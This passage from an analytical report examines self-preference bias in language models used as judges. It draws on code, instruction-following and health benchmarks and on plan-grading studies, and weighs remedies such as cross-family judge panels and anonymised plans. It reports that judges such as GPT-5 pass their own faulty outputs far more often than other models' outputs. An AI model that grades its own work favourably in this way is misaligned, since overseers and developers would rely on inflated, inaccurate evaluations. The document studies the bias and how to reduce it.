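Strong models may make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot, but this doesn't fully explain the high ratio. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program, depending on the other model. A model that misread a problem when writing the program may misread it the same way when judging, which would produce a high ratio even without a preference for its own style.

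On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a wide 95% interval (0.48 to 2.53) because GPT-5 had failed only 32 instructions.

On HealthBench, the researchers measured how far each judge's scores differed from the panel's, after adjusting for that judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5. The two Llama models had ratios below 1. These figures are less certain than those for code because a judge that disagrees with the panel may be right.

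Self-preference also depends on the format of the judgment. On IFEval, the nine open models showed much stronger self-preference when they compared two outputs side by side than when they scored one at a time. Both contact-centre evaluators avoid the side-by-side format, because the only other plan the judge sees is the reference. Judging one criterion at a time may limit halo effects, but it produced slightly more self-preference than judging all the criteria at once.

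### Why another study found no self-preference

Lin also looked for self-preference and found none. Luna's judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 of full marks and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet 5's judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.864. Both families rated Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher, and the gap was larger when the judge was Luna.

The two studies can be reconciled because they measure different things. Lin compares average scores, and the average answer lost only about 13% of the marks. If a judge restored an extra tenth of the marks lost by answers from its own model family, their average would rise by about 0.013, which is hard to detect with 24 questions. Even GPT-5's ratio of 20 changed its overall score on LiveCodeBench by only about 0.02 on the same scale.

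The official answers probably helped as well. When Lin removed the criteria from the rubric but kept the official answer, the judges agreed as closely as before, with a reliability of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 0.074. A judge with an official answer can compare a response with it directly. On LiveCodeBench, even a judge given the correct output has to work out what the program would do, and its misconceptions can affect this step.

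Differences between models may explain some of the rest. The Claude judges in Pombal and colleagues' study had ratios between 0.90 and 1.15 on IFEval and HealthBench, so a null result for a newer Claude model on exam answers isn't surprising. Lin cautions that the experiment used only one model per family, so it can't separate self-preference from other differences between the two models.

A reference plan is somewhere between an official answer and a unit test. It lists the expected steps, but the judge still has to decide whether a differently worded step does the same job. I therefore expect some self-preference in plan judging, though less than GPT-5 showed on code.

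### When Claude judges Claude's plans

In the contact-centre study, Claude Sonnet 4 graded its own plans and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It didn't rank its own plans near the top with either evaluator. This rules out only a bias strong enough to put them there, because a neutral judge might have ranked them even lower.

The judge's high agreement with human annotators doesn't help either, because the validation plans didn't include any of Claude's.

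Nathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Claude's and GPT-5's metric-wise rankings, which makes it unlikely that the whole ranking is a product of Claude's preferences. But the correlation doesn't rule out that Claude favored the three Claude models. If GPT-5 had agreed with Claude except in placing each of those three models five places lower, the correlation would still have been 0.78.

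GPT-5 isn't neutral either, because four of the fourteen planners are OpenAI models. On LiveCodeBench, it was almost 12 times as likely to accept an incorrect solution from gpt-oss-120B, also an OpenAI model, as one from an unrelated model. If Claude models fell and OpenAI models rose when GPT-5 replaced the previous judge, that would suggest family preference, but it wouldn't show which judge was biased. A Gemini or Qwen judge would be a better check, since neither family has a planner in the study.

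The *Agent Planning Benchmark* has a similar problem, because its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is also one of the twelve models it tests. GPT-5 beat Gemini at writing whole plans, but Gemini came first at choosing the next steps in a task. It got 80.1% correct, compared with 77.4% for GPT-5.

A modest self-preference could account for that lead. In Sun and colleagues' validation, the judge accepted about 14% of flawed responses. If the two models were equally good and the judge made errors at its usual rates on GPT-5's responses, it would have to accept about 26% of Gemini's flawed responses to produce the gap. That is 1.8 times the rate for GPT-5, about the same ratio as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on LiveCodeBench. A 2.7-point lead is therefore too small to rule out bias, though this doesn't show that the judge was biased.

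### What reduces self-preference

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different model family than any of the planners. This may not remove the bias completely, because models from different companies can still be similar if one was trained on another's outputs or if they share training data. The judge from another family can also be less accurate. In the planning benchmark's validation, the choice of judge changed agreement with people by more than ten points, which could easily outweigh a small self-preference.

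Pombal and colleagues combined five judges, one from each family, by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, this reduced the ratio for GPT-5's outputs from 20.15 to 4.18 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to be sure of. A vote can't remove mistakes that the judges share, and the five judges tended to pass the same failed tests.

The researchers conclude that accurate judges are the most important part of a panel. Their regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average self-preference of the individual members, not that of the panel. More accurate judges also have higher ratios in the regression, as the case of GPT-5 would suggest.

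With the metric-wise evaluator, a panel of five judges scoring seven criteria makes 35 calls per plan, or 490,000 for the full set of test plans. Using two or three judges, and leaving out any from the planner's family, would reduce the number of calls. Different judges would then score different planners' plans, so the scores would need to be adjusted for how lenient each judge is.

Removing the planner's name from the prompt is sensible but probably not enough to prevent self-preference. The prompts used by Pombal and colleagues didn't name the writer, and the bias still appeared. When the nine open models tried to identify their own programs, their combined ratio was 1.88 for those they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. Recognition may cause the bias, or the features that make a program recognisable may also make its faults harder for that model to detect.

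A JSON plan reveals less than an essay about which model wrote it, but the wording of its instructions could still be recognisable. A program could standardise the spacing and field order after the format check. Having another model reword the instructions would hide more, but it could also repair or add a fault through an edit that looks harmless, such as changing "interactions" to "calls" in the refund plan.

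More reasoning doesn't seem to help. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 1.56 to 1.63. All four figures have wide margins of error.

Checks written in code treat every planner alike, so they avoid self-preference. Even on IFEval, whose instructions a short script can verify, GPT-5 wrongly passed 22% of its own failures, compared with 15% of those by unrelated models. But tool choice and query adherence, which are worth 35 of the contact-centre evaluator's 100 points, would still need a language model to judge them.

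The correction for pass rates described earlier can also remove self-preference if people grade a sample of plans from every planner. The overestimation rate is 1 minus the judge's specificity, so a specificity measured separately for each planner already includes any favouritism. However, this takes a lot of grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 14% and 26% in the example above, a developer would need about 170 flawed plans from each of the two planners.
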